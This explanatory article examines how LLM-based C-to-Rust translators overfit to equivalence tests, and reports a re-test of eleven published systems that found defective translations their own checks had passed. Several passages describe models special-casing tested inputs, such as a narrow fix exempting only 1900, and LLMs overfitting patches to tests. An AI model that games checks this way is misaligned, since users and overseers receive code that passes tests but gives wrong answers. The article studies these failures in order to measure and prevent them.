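# Overfitting to equivalence tests in C-to-Rust translation by language models

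## How translation loops use equivalence tests, and what overfitting to them means

C-to-Rust translation rewrites existing C programs in Rust, a newer systems programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. A growing number of research systems automate this, most of them with large language models (LLMs). Because a model can write Rust that compiles but behaves differently from the C, the systems check each translation, usually by running both programs on the same inputs and sending any differences back to the model for correction. They accept the Rust when no differences remain, but it may still match the C only on the inputs they tried. Overfitting occurs when the correction process itself produces this narrow agreement.

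### Why organizations want their C in Rust

C leaves memory management to the programmer. A C program can compile even if it reads past the end of an array or uses memory after releasing it. Attackers use such errors to read private data or insert their own code. Microsoft has attributed 70% of its catalogued vulnerabilities to memory safety errors, a figure that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) cite as a motive for their work in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*.

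Safe Rust prevents these errors with rules about references. At any moment, a piece of data can have either one reference that may change it or any number that may only read it, and no reference may outlive the data. Code in blocks marked `unsafe` may also use raw pointers, as C does, so these errors can still occur there. Older rule-based translators such as c2rust convert C line by line and produce mostly unsafe Rust, so much of the risk remains. LLMs write safer and more natural Rust, but the way they work doesn't guarantee that it behaves the same as the original C.

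The demand comes from governments as well as companies. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) reports that the US government has urged a move to memory-safe languages, and that the defence research agency DARPA runs TRACTOR, a programme to translate C to Rust automatically. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has three Amazon co-authors, reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services were still translating legacy code by hand, slowly and with errors.

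### One pass through a repair loop

To check a translation, a system needs a reference for the correct output, which software testers call an oracle. The original C program can serve as the oracle, because the system can run it and record its output. This doesn't work for inputs that trigger undefined behaviour, which is any operation the C standard gives no meaning, such as signed integer overflow or a read past the end of an array. Any Rust result is consistent with the C on those inputs, so a difference between the two programs doesn't show that the translation is wrong.

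FLOURINE, the system that Eniser and colleagues built, has the repair loop in a plain form:

1. The model receives the source program with instructions to translate it, and writes a candidate in Rust.
2. The system compiles the candidate. If the compiler reports errors, the model gets them back and repairs the code. If the code still does not compile, the run ends in failure.
3. A fuzzer, which is a program that generates many inputs automatically, runs the original and the Rust on each input and compares the results.
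4. If the fuzzer finds no difference before a set time runs out, the system accepts the Rust.
5. If the fuzzer does find one, it returns a counterexample, made up of the input, the expected output and the output that the Rust gave. A feedback strategy turns this into a new prompt, and the cycle starts again, until a candidate passes or the budget of attempts runs out.

A differential test runs both programs on the same input and compares their results. The harness is the code that supplies the inputs and makes the comparison. It often also has to convert data between languages, since an array in the C source may become a growable vector in one Rust translation and a borrowed slice in another. Inputs that the loop ran, whose results could shape the translation, are called loop inputs, and all others are held out.

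In step 4, the loop accepts a translation if the fuzzer finds no difference between it and the source program. Eniser and colleagues define a translation as correct if p(s) = M′(p′(M(s))) for every state s of the source program, where p is the source, p′ is the translation, and M and M′ convert program states into the other language and back. No fuzzer can try every state, so the loop accepts translations after checking far fewer states than the definition covers.

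In *SYZYGY*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024) define the task as producing a safe Rust program whose outputs are equivalent to the C program's on a given set of test inputs. The definition requires equivalence only on those inputs, so a lookup table holding the right answer for each one would satisfy it. They acknowledge that relying on tests makes their approach only as sound as the tests are reliable. Li and colleagues formalize this limit as a generalization gap.

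Syzygy, Shetty and colleagues' system, translates and tests one small unit at a time, usually a function. It runs the C program's top-level tests and records the inputs and outputs of each inner function. An LLM then converts the recorded values into Rust tests. If the new Rust function passes, the system commits it to the codebase and moves to the next; if it fails, the model gets the error and tries again. An inner function is therefore tested only on values it received during the top-level tests. A wrong function that passes also becomes part of the codebase in which the system tests later functions.

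Hassnain surveyed 34 C-to-Rust translators that use LLMs and found 25 with a repair loop that runs the code on inputs. Six of the 25 report results on inputs that the loop never used, two of them only for a subset. For the other 19, readers cannot tell from the published success rate whether the translations also work on inputs outside the loop.

### A constructed example: the number of days in a year

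In an invented example, a C function takes a year and returns 366 for leap years and 365 for all others. Leap years are the multiples of 4, except century years that are not multiples of 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A model translates the function into Rust but keeps only the first part of the rule, returning 366 whenever `y % 4` is 0. The loop tests both versions on 2000, 2023 and 2024, and their outputs match for all three years.

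Then the fuzzer tries 1900. The C code returns 365 and the Rust code returns 366, so the model receives the counterexample. It can add the missing century rule or a condition that exempts only the year 1900. Either way, the Rust now passes all four loop inputs, and the loop stops.

| Version of the Rust | Returns 366 when | Loop inputs (1900, 2000, 2023, 2024) | Wrong years, 2000 to 2399 |
|---|---|---|---|
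| First draft | y is a multiple of 4 | fails 1900 | 2100, 2200, 2300 |
| General repair | y is a multiple of 4, and is either no century year or a multiple of 400 | passes all | none |
| Narrow repair | y is a multiple of 4 and is not 1900 | passes all | 2100, 2200, 2300 |

The calendar rule repeats every 400 years, so the range from 2000 to 2399 covers every case. The narrow repair makes as many errors in that range as the draft it replaced, because the feedback corrected only one year, and that year is outside the range.

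Suppose a tester draws held-out years independently and at random from the range. One draw misses the three bad years with probability 397/400, so n draws all miss them with probability (397/400)ⁿ. This is about 0.47 for 100 draws, so the wrong program would pass a hundred fresh tests nearly half the time. For 400 draws it is about 0.05. Running each of the 400 years once would find all three errors, but random draws repeat some years and skip others. The calculation no longer holds once the tester feeds the results back to the model, because those years then become loop inputs like the first four.

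The size of the gap also depends on where the held-out inputs come from. The narrow repair is right on 100% of its loop inputs and 99.25% of all 400 years, a gap of only 0.75 percentage points. All three errors fall on century years that need the missing rule, where the repair is right for 1900 and wrong for 2100, 2200 and 2300. A fair measurement draws the held-out inputs the same way as the loop inputs. If the loop's fuzzer favours edge cases, a held-out set of ordinary years will make the translation look better than it is.

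### Four ways for wrong code to pass

If a translation passes its check but gives a wrong answer for 2100, the user cannot tell from that answer alone why the check missed the error. The cause may be under-testing, overfitting, special-casing or a weakened check, and these have different remedies.

Under-testing means that a defect survives because no check ran an exposing input, which is one that makes the defect produce a wrong output or a crash. If the fuzzer had never tried 1900, the first draft would have passed on 2000, 2023 and 2024 with no revision. An investigator can recognize under-testing alone by running an exposing input on the first draft, where the defect is already present before any feedback. Hassnain re-tested the published output of eleven translators and found 86 defective translations that the systems' own checks had accepted. For 81 of these, the released check never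 compared the two programs on an exposing input, in some cases because a verifier never reached its comparison. The study examined finished translations, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 81 had also been shaped by feedback.

A Rust translation is overfitted if it agrees with the C better on loop inputs than on comparable held-out inputs because the system chose or edited it to pass the loop inputs. An overfitted program that passes the loop is also under-tested, since an input that exposed the bug would have stopped it. One bug on one held-out input therefore cannot establish overfitting, because under-testing alone could explain it. Establishing it requires comparing scores on loop inputs with scores on fresh inputs from the same source, preferably for the first draft as well as the final version. In the calendar example, the narrow repair raises the score on the four loop inputs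 from 75% to 100% but does not change the score on the years 2000 to 2399.

This can happen without any edit aimed at a particular input. Syzygy has the model write several candidates for each unit and uses the tests to filter them. One of FLOURINE's four feedback strategies ignores the counterexample and repeats the original prompt, which may produce a better draft. Suppose the model in the calendar example had also written a candidate that treats every century year as an ordinary year. Up to 2399, that candidate is wrong only for 2000. The three starting inputs include 2000, so the tests would reject it and keep the first draft, which is worse because it is wrong for three years, although neither program contains anything suspicious.

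Special-casing does leave evidence in the code, which returns the right answer for particular tested inputs without implementing the general rule, as the narrow repair does for 1900. An investigator can search the Rust for constants that appear among the test inputs but have no counterpart in the C, then test similar inputs, such as 2100. It is harder to tell whether the special-casing was deliberate, because a model could write the same line whether it understood the century rule and avoided the work or misread the counterexample as a lone exception. Only a record of the agent's reasoning and commands can distinguish these cases, and that record may be incomplete.

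With a weakened check, the comparison is missing. The tests may include and even run an input that would expose a difference, but the difference goes undetected because someone removed the test, or because the harness ignores the output or stops before it compares anything. A harness that ran both calendar functions on 2100 and checked only whether they finished normally would pass every version in the table above. This cause is the easiest to confirm because rerunning the old inputs with a complete comparison reveals the failures. Testers can also confirm it through mutation analysis, in which they plant known bugs in a program and count how many the check catches.

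### Where the idea comes from: program repair in 2015

Researchers encountered all of this in automated program repair, before LLMs could translate code. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for an edit that makes every test pass, which is also the condition for stopping a translation loop. GenProg, the best-known tool, used genetic search to evolve patches. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, and favoured patches that passed more tests. Evaluations of such tools mostly judged a patch by the tests that had guided the search.

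*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) scored the patches on a second test suite that the tools had not seen. The study used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, all homework from an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. Each program had two independent suites of six to ten tests each. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification. The researchers built the other mainly by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's possible paths and generates inputs to cover them, on a reference solution.

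The researchers ran GenProg and a second repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. They gave each tool samples of different sizes from that suite and ran every combination with 20 random seeds, for 62,240 attempts per tool. Each tool found a patch for somewhat under 60% of the buggy programs. Every patch necessarily passed all the tests its tool had used. When the tools had the full instructor suite, the median patch from each passed 75.0% of the held-out KLEE tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

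The two suites were generated by different methods, so part of that 25-point gap could reflect harder tests in the second one. The comparison with the unpatched programs is stronger evidence of overfitting. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, both tools were more likely to lower its score on the held-out suite than to raise it. The patches made the one failing test pass but broke behaviour that no repair test covered. Patches also did worse on the held-out tests when the tools worked from smaller samples of the repair suite.

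GenProg's search produced such a patch for one of the homework tasks, finding the median of three numbers. A student's function passed five of the six KLEE tests and six of the seven instructor tests, and failed on inputs where the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second. Using the KLEE tests, GenProg deleted one condition and inserted another that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. The patched function passed all six KLEE tests, because only one of them, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. The patched function failed the instructor's tests (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2), which the student's original function had passed.

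Smith and colleagues then swapped the suites and found that patches built on the KLEE tests generalized much worse than patches built on the instructor's. Translation loops may have the same problem, because their inputs also tend to come from a generator, although a fuzzer can run far more than ten inputs. To reduce overfitting, they tried trimming patches to their smallest working form, which had no measurable effect, and taking a majority vote among several patches for the same bug, which helped slightly at best. The students also overfitted, though they saw only how many tests passed and not the tests themselves. The tools did not do significantly worse than the students. The study covered only programs of 13 to 24 lines and two tools that could make a narrow range of edits.

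*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg's results on larger software. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Qi and colleagues applied the 414 published patches and ran the patched programs on the inputs of the original tests. The patches had officially passed those tests, but only 110 gave correct output on all of the inputs.

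The cause was a weakened check. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, not what it had written to the image file, and this let through 137 of the 155 libtiff patches. The test script for PHP was a PHP program, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could make the script report success when a test had failed. A patch that crashed the script could also pass, because the harness discarded the part of the exit status that would have shown the crash.

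Qi and colleagues judged only five of the 110 patches that did pass their tests to be correct, which left GenProg with correct patches for two of the 105 defects. In effect, 104 of the 110 only deleted functionality. Typically, one test exercised a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the failing test pass. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a known security hole. To see how little passing the tests proved, the researchers wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove or disable code. Kali produced patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two.

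Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, better tests. They repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added tests against those as well, it produced none. One explanation is that GenProg was unable to write correct patches for most of these defects, so stricter tests could only reject the patches it did write. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result on 224 Java bugs. Generated tests often changed the patch that a tool produced but seldom turned a wrong patch into a correct one. An LLM has no such limit on what it can write, so stricter tests can help more in a translation loop than they could with GenProg.

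Overfitting also occurs in repair tools that came after the early search tools. In a follow-up in *Empirical Software Engineering*, Le, Thung and colleagues found it in tools that derive patches from logical constraints, partly on the same student programs. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found it in LLM-based repair of Python projects, with two models. According to that study, letting a model refine its patch against tests may resolve some more issues but also increases overfitting. Those tests were written for bugs whose correct fix the tool did not yet know, whereas a C-to-Rust system can get the right output for almost any new input by running the C program.

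## A re-test of eleven published translators against their original C

Anyone with both the C and the Rust can re-test a published translation by running the two on new inputs. Hassnain did this for eleven systems and found, for each one, at least one published translation that crashes or gives a wrong output on an input for which the C defines a result. There were 126 such translations, and 86 of them had passed the developers' own checks.

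### Which systems the re-test covers

Hassnain first surveyed 69 C-to-Rust projects made public by 31 October 2026 and found 34 that use a language model to write or repair the Rust and report a success rate from an automated check. In 25 of them, the repair loop runs the translated code on test inputs, and six of these also report results on held-out inputs. In eight others, the loop doesn't run the code on any inputs, so the model has no test results to fit and every evaluation input is new to it. The remaining system, Heimdall, doesn't run the code on inputs at any stage.

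A held-out score measures the translations, but not the check itself. Only Heimdall's developers measured their check by giving it Rust that they knew to be wrong and counting how often it rejected the code. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The system compiles the C and the Rust to the same bytecode and compares them by symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns instead of fixed values. It verified 109 of 115 translations as equivalent, under the assumptions of its model. When it finds a difference, a developer still has to work out which program is wrong, because the Rust may have fixed a bug in the C.

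Hassnain re-tested every system whose developers had released both the C and their own Rust in a form that runs as an ordinary program. This excluded Heimdall, whose programs need the kernel, and Rustine, whose C did not build. The remaining eleven are VERT, FLOURINE, Syzygy, C2SaferRust, SACTOR, RustMap, RustAssure, PtrTrans, His2Trans, AdaTrans, and Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR. Only the last two have reported held-out results.

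### How the re-test identifies a defect

Fixed scripts generated all but three of the inputs, and no language model took part in this step. The inputs depended on the kind of code under test. For an integer argument, the scripts generated the minimum and maximum of its range, the numbers next to powers of two, and some values in between. For a command-line program, they generated up to 3,000 cases per utility, using single flags and pairs of flags on a fixed set of files that included an empty one. For a library, they generated fixed sequences of calls.

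For each input, the harness compares everything the two programs produce: return values, printed output, exit codes, error messages and written files. It never compares an output more strictly than the system's own check did, and in four systems it ignores floating-point differences below about one part in a million. A difference only in the error messages does not count as a defect.

A difference also counts only if the C has no undefined behaviour on that input. To establish this, Hassnain required the C to meet three conditions:

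1. It runs cleanly under sanitizers, which are compiler tools that report invalid memory accesses and undefined operations while a program runs. It has to do so when built with GCC and again when built with Clang.
2. It gives identical results at three levels of compiler optimization. If a program reads memory that it never set, its output may change from one level to the next. AddressSanitizer, the sanitizer that checks memory accesses here, does not detect such reads.
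3. It gives identical results whether the compiler treats C's plain `char` type as signed or unsigned. The byte `0xC2` stands for −62 in the first case and 194 in the second.

If any of these runs failed or timed out, the input did not count, so the rule probably excludes some real defects. It can also let undefined behaviour through. In one program, the C code read leftover data from the stack, which the sanitizers missed, and Hassnain had to exclude that case by hand.

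One mistake can make thousands of inputs fail, so Hassnain traced each difference to its cause in the Rust source and counted each cause as one defect, however many inputs it affected. Counting failures instead can exaggerate the number of defects. When Yuan, Mao and colleagues translated a URL parser for *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025), 12 unit tests failed but only two functions needed repair, because ten of the failing functions called the same faulty helper.

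The procedure produced 180 candidate defects. Hassnain dropped 12 because the C had undefined behaviour or the input broke a documented precondition, four because they were hangs or build failures, and one because its cause remained unclear. Hassnain dropped three more under rules added after seeing the cases, such as one on values that the C standard leaves unspecified. Adding rules that late can bias a count, but these lowered the total by only three.

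### What the re-test found

Of the remaining 160 defects, 93 are outright errors: wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C still defines a result. In 12 cases the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C, so some users might prefer the Rust. The last defect involves shifting negative numbers, where Hassnain takes the documented behaviour of GCC and Clang as the reference.

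The re-test covered just under 1,000 translations in total, of which about one in eight was defective. The translations range from functions that read a single field of a data structure to an entire compression library, so this proportion is not an error rate for C-to-Rust translation as a whole.

| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective and accepted by the system's own check | Repair loop runs inputs |
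|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | yes |
| Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | yes |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 (13 without a verdict) | yes |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no verdict | yes |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no verdict | no |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | no verdict | no |

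Outright errors occur in 56 of the 86 accepted translations. For 81 of the 86, the check made no comparison on an input that exposes a defect. For three of the other five, the check ran such an input but compared only part of the result. Where the artifacts record which inputs the checks ran, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations show only on inputs that the check had not run.

Two systems, VERT and Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, account for 74 of the 86 accepted translations, and the other nine account for 12. VERT's released check often never reached its comparison, while more than half of the accepted ACTOR defects are differences in how the programs read numbers. The total therefore depends heavily on two artifacts that happened to contain many small programs, and a survey with a different mix could have produced a much lower or higher number. The mix does not affect the finding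 that all eleven systems released wrong code.

### Syzygy and the empty input

Syzygy's Rust translation of Zopfli, Google's compression library, mishandles empty input. In the copy of Zopfli's source code hosted by DragonFly BSD, an operating system project, the main compression function processes input in a `do`–`while` loop, which runs once before checking whether any input is left. With automatic block type selection, the C therefore writes one empty ten-bit block for empty input, which can carry the end-of-data marker, while the Rust writes nothing.

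Shetty and colleagues had tested this translation far more heavily than most. They used 26 test inputs to help build it, then ran a million random ones totaling more than 20 gigabytes, which covered 95% of the lines and 83% of the branches in the C. Each random input was between 10 and 10 million characters long, so the generator could not produce the one input that mattered, an empty one. In the calendar example, each random draw lowers the chance of missing the wrong years. Here the chance of missing the error would have stayed at 100% even after a billion draws. The coverage report may have contained a clue, since the C has a few lines that run only for an empty block and the million inputs may never have reached them.

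The comparison was also narrower than the re-test's. Shetty and colleagues compared the two programs' compression ratios, and two outputs of the same length have the same ratio even if every byte differs. For an empty input, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

The million inputs also stopped being held out once Shetty and colleagues used them to guide a repair. The translation had passed its earlier tests but crashed on some of the new inputs. Shetty and colleagues traced the crash to one function, gave the failing test to the model and had it repair the code. The repaired program passed all million, but the published result does not measure how it performs on fresh inputs. Shetty and colleagues attribute the crash to the less comprehensive tests in the first run. They also made a cheaper translation, mostly with GPT-4o, which passed every intermediate test and then crashed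 on some long inputs.

Both crashes show that passing the loop's tests did not guarantee correct behaviour on other inputs. Neither shows overfitting, because 26 inputs could easily have missed a mistake present since the first draft. It is also unclear whether the empty-input defect came from overfitting, because the released files contain neither the test inputs nor a recorded verdict.

### PtrTrans and RustAssure, whose loops run no inputs

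Yuan and colleagues' system, PtrTrans, analyses how a whole C project uses its pointers and passes this information to a language model, which translates the project one unit at a time. If a unit does not compile, the model receives the compiler's errors, the related code and its pointer information, and tries again. Testing begins only after translation. A language model writes a harness for each function with observable behaviour, a fuzzer generates inputs for it, and the researchers select at least three input-output pairs per harness. A language model turns these pairs into unit tests, and the reported equivalence rate is the share of translated functions that pass.

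The only Rust that Yuan and colleagues released is their translation of quadtree, a library that stores points by repeatedly dividing an area into quarters. They report that 87.5% of its functions are equivalent to the C, on tests that cover 94% of the C's lines. Hassnain found that the Rust search function checks only the top level of the tree. A user of the library would notice this quickly, but a test that stored one point at the top and looked it up would not reveal it. The release includes no verdicts for individual functions, so the search function may be among the 12.5% that failed, and it is unclear whether the tests missed the defect.

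In *RustAssure*, Bai and Palit (2025) tried to avoid dependence on particular inputs. They run each function symbolically in KLEE, the same tool that generated tests for the program repair study, and obtain a formula for each output. If the C and Rust formulas match after adjustments for differences between the languages, they count the outputs as equivalent. This method covers every input in principle, but Bai and Palit limited each run to three hours and gave Rust slices a fixed length of 100 elements. KLEE reached between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the program and the model.

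They also replaced the results of external calls with new unknowns, so they could check a function even when the functions it calls didn't compile. The drawback shows in libcsv, a library that reads comma-separated files and passes each field to a function supplied by the user. With one option switched on, the C code passes a null pointer for an empty field without quotation marks, so the user can tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. GPT-4o's translation gave the field a type that cannot be null, so the user could no longer tell the two lines apart. The difference appeared in 12 of Hassnain's 360 cases. In the released version of the check, a placeholder replaces the user's function, so the check cannot detect what that function receives.

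Bai and Palit report a recall of 100% on libcsv, meaning they found no bug that their check had missed. They looked for missed bugs by running 39 of the library's existing tests against the Rust and reviewing the code by hand. The re-test suggests that this search was not thorough enough to support the figure. It does not directly disprove the figure, because the released files record no verdict for the parsing function. The re-test also discounted an entry on Bai and Palit's bug list, a decoding difference in the Unicode library u8c that depends on whether `char` is signed.

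PtrTrans and RustAssure both send compiler errors back to the model, PtrTrans with its pointer information and RustAssure with requests to remove unsafe code. Neither sends test results that the model could fit, so test feedback cannot explain either system's defect, and wrong translations can arise without overfitting.

### How much of this is overfitting

The figure of 81 out of 86 shows that the checks failed mostly because inputs were missing or comparisons never took place, and rarely because they compared only part of an output. It is not strong evidence about what caused the defects. The high share mostly follows from how a check works, since a check that compares every output and records its verdict correctly can accept a defective translation only if it never ran an input that exposes the defect. The share would be equally high whether the defects were all in the models' first drafts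 or the models introduced them while fixing failed tests.

The re-test includes no first drafts, so it cannot show which defects came from feedback. Its scripts also favour the ends of ranges and unusual combinations of flags, and they rarely produced an input that a system's own check had used. A translation may therefore score worse on these inputs than on those from its feedback loop only because the new ones are harder. A fair comparison would draw new inputs from each system's own generator, but several of the artifacts do not record what their checks ran.

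His2Trans, PtrTrans and RustAssure run no inputs during repair, so their four defective translations cannot be overfitted to test inputs. Two of those four are among the 86 that passed a check. Test results could have shaped the other 84, but the paper's figures do not allow an estimate of how many they did. Three AdaTrans programs come closest to showing an effect of feedback, because they match the recorded answers used in the repair loop where the original C gives different ones. Hassnain's defect categories do not separate special-casing from other mistakes.

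The study is therefore best read as evidence of under-testing on a large scale. This still matters for overfitting, because tests that miss defects in a first draft would also miss defects that a repair introduces.

### How reliable the counts are

The re-test's harnesses can miss defects too, and Hassnain used mutation analysis to measure how often they do. The planted bugs were small: a changed operator, a constant off by one or, in VERT's case, an integer calculation done in floating point. PtrTrans's harness caught 91% of 64 planted bugs, after Hassnain had repaired the broken search. C2SaferRust's caught only 20% of 1,892, largely because its inputs never reached much of the code. A translation that passed the re-test may therefore still be wrong, and 160 is more likely to be too low than too high. Dividing the number of defects by these percentages would not give a better estimate,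 because models also make other kinds of mistakes, such as ignoring a parameter, which may be easier or harder to catch than the planted bugs.

The preprint has a single author, who used an assistant based on Claude Opus 5.5 to group the differences into defects, classify them and propose which to exclude. The assistant also helped to write the code and draft the paper. To test the labels, Hassnain classified 12 cases without seeing the assistant's answers. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample and on the class of eight. They disagreed on whether two of the 12 cases should count at all, and a re-run showed that the assistant had wrongly excluded a real defect in one of them. If the 12 had been a simple random sample, two disagreements would be compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere between about 2% and 48%.

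These doubts affect some numbers more than others. Every counted defect has an input on which anyone can run both programs and see the difference, and Hassnain confirmed each cause in the source code. When the crashes and the wrong outputs in integer code were rerun with different build settings, 86 of 88 still occurred. The split between outright errors and edge cases depends more on judgement, as does what counts as a broken precondition.

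The selection is harder to correct for. The 23 systems outside the re-test may be better or worse than the eleven in it, and developers who release runnable code may be more careful than those who do not. For some of the eleven, the released files differ from the results in the paper. SACTOR's developers did not publish the translations behind their headline figures, and FLOURINE's released successes include 20 files that its own check had rejected. Several artifacts contain code from older models, such as GPT-4o for PtrTrans and RustAssure and OpenAI's o1 models for Syzygy. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but Syzygy's generated tests would still lack an empty input, and RustAssure's check would still be unable to observe a callback.

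## Checks that passed wrong Rust because they compared too little

To catch a wrong translation, a test harness has to execute the faulty code, keep the output of both programs and treat a difference as a failure. Running more inputs does not help if the harness never compares what the two programs do with them. Hassnain found gaps in this process in the released checks of five systems: VERT, SACTOR, RustMap, C2SaferRust and His2Trans. Each system's checks had passed at least one translation that gives wrong answers.

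### A proof that never reaches its assertion

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, set out to prove that a translation matches its source instead of only testing it. They compile the C to WebAssembly, a low-level format that most major languages can target, and use a rule-based tool to convert that into Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the C, so it serves as a reference copy. A language model writes a readable candidate, and VERT compares the two in up to three stages:

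1. A testing tool called bolero runs both on random inputs. If it finds no difference within 120 seconds, the candidate passes.
2. Kani, a model checker, runs both on symbolic inputs, which stand for many values at once, and looks for a value on which the outputs differ. In this bounded stage, it follows loops only up to a set number of turns.
3. Kani raises that number until it can prove that no loop runs longer. A candidate that passes this full verification matches the reference copy on every input the harness can generate.

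If a stage produces a counterexample, VERT adds it to the next prompt. The model gets up to 20 attempts.

The comparison only makes sense if both versions receive the same input. In the released Kani harness, the candidate runs at the fixed value 12, and the reference copy then draws a symbolic value, which can be 0 or 1. Hassnain found that execution never reaches the assertion that the outputs are equal. A model checker reports success when it finds no execution that violates an assertion, so this harness would pass whatever the assertion was. Verification researchers call this a vacuous pass.

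None of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's records involved a comparison, and 21 of them were for translations that Hassnain found to be defective. The comparisons may be missing because Kani does not follow an execution beyond a set number of loop iterations. A function that loops 12 times for the input 12, for example, may hit the limit before it reaches the assertion.

One of the 21 is the function `HEXAGONAL_NUMBER`. The C computes n(2n − 1). The Rust sums 2i − 1 for i from 1 to n, which equals n². For n = 3, the C returns 3 × 5 = 15 and the Rust returns 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

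| n | C: n(2n − 1) | Rust: n² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 12 | 276 | 144 |

The two results differ by n(2n − 1) − n² = n(n − 1), which is zero only when n is 0 or 1, the only values the reference copy can draw. This function would therefore still have passed a harness that gave both versions the same value from that range, although running both at 12 would have exposed the error. If execution had reached the released assertion, it would have compared the candidate's 144 with a 0 or a 1. A correct translation would also have failed, because it returns 276 for 12.

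The bolero stage should have caught the error, since every n from 2 to 32,768 exposes it. But the released command only replays a saved collection of inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmarks come with one. VERT's records mark all 48 defective translations as having passed bolero but don't show whether it generated inputs or replayed them. When Hassnain let bolero generate inputs for 30 seconds per function, it reported failures for 24 of the 36 defective functions that take plain numbers. The recorded passes are therefore unlikely to have come from the 120-second random runs that Yang and colleagues describe.

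But turning the fuzzer on would not have been enough, because only six of those 24 failures were real differences on inputs where the C has defined behaviour. In `HEXAGONAL_NUMBER`, for example, the C's multiplication overflows for every n above 32,768, so most random 32-bit values can't show whether the translation is correct. A repair loop that passed such failures to the model would often have prompted it to fix the wrong thing.

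### Output repaired or discarded before the comparison

A harness can also run both programs correctly and then lose the evidence that they differ. In *RustMap*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate bzip2, a compression program of more than 7,000 lines. Their repair loop prints variable values in the C and the Rust, narrows down where they begin to differ, and gives the model both code fragments with the values before and after the C fragment. They report that the finished program can compress and decompress their test files, and claim correctness only for the tests they ran.

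Hassnain found that every file the Rust program compresses starts with 5,000 zero bytes. The ordinary decompressor rejects these files, even for RustMap's own test files. RustMap's check first runs the output through `bzip2recover`, which salvages intact blocks from damaged archives. It then decompresses the salvaged data with the C program, and the result passes.

The translation has three more defects. It changes every byte from `0x80` upwards to `0xFF`, encodes runs of identical bytes wrongly, and crashes on a one-byte file. Bytes in that upper range are common in images and accented text, but RustMap's check ran only five inputs, and none of them exposed any of the three defects. A more varied set of files would have revealed them, but not the zero bytes, because the recovery tool would have removed those every time.

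*C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) starts from c2rust's rule-based translation and has GPT-4o mini rewrite it piece by piece into safer Rust. If a rewrite doesn't compile and pass end-to-end tests within five attempts, the system restores the old code. The paper describes the result as correct "modulo the test cases" and reports that the final programs still pass all the tests.

One of those programs is `head`, which prints the beginning of a file. When the rewritten version reads from a pipe, it drops any data at the end that doesn't fill a whole buffer. On the file from its own acceptance test, it loses 4,095 bytes. The test misses this because it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux device that rejects every write as though the disk were full, and checks only the exit status and error message. This is a sensible way to test whether `head` reports a failed write, but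 it leaves no output to compare.

### When the verdict does not match the tests

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) present SACTOR in *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis*. SACTOR translates in two steps, first into Rust that keeps the C's interface and then into more natural Rust. To check the first step, they link each translated function into the original C program in place of the function it replaces, and run the program's own tests. They call the result "soft equivalence" and say that the tests compare the outputs of the two versions.

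SACTOR's released check accepted a wrong translation of a program called Holdem-Odds because it reads only the test's exit code. A placeholder function in the Rust returns true for every card. The test runs this code and prints that it failed, but exits with code 0, which signals success. The libtiff test scripts that let through most of GenProg's patches for that library also checked only the exit code. SACTOR's check accepted four other defective translations, but those differ from the C only on inputs that its tests do not run.

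RustMap's check for its smaller programs compared too much. Besides bzip2, Cai and colleagues translated 125 short programs from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages. They report that all 125 give the same output as the C. But the check in the released files compares whole logs and finds a difference in every program, so it cannot show which translations are correct.

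After Hassnain normalized spacing, letter case and decimal precision, 13 programs still gave different results. Two of them solve a packing problem, and one keeps one item out of 22 while the other keeps one out of nine. Another reads the Roman numeral MCmxC as 1000. The Rosetta programs take no input, so a comparison that ignored only formatting was enough to find these errors without extra tests.

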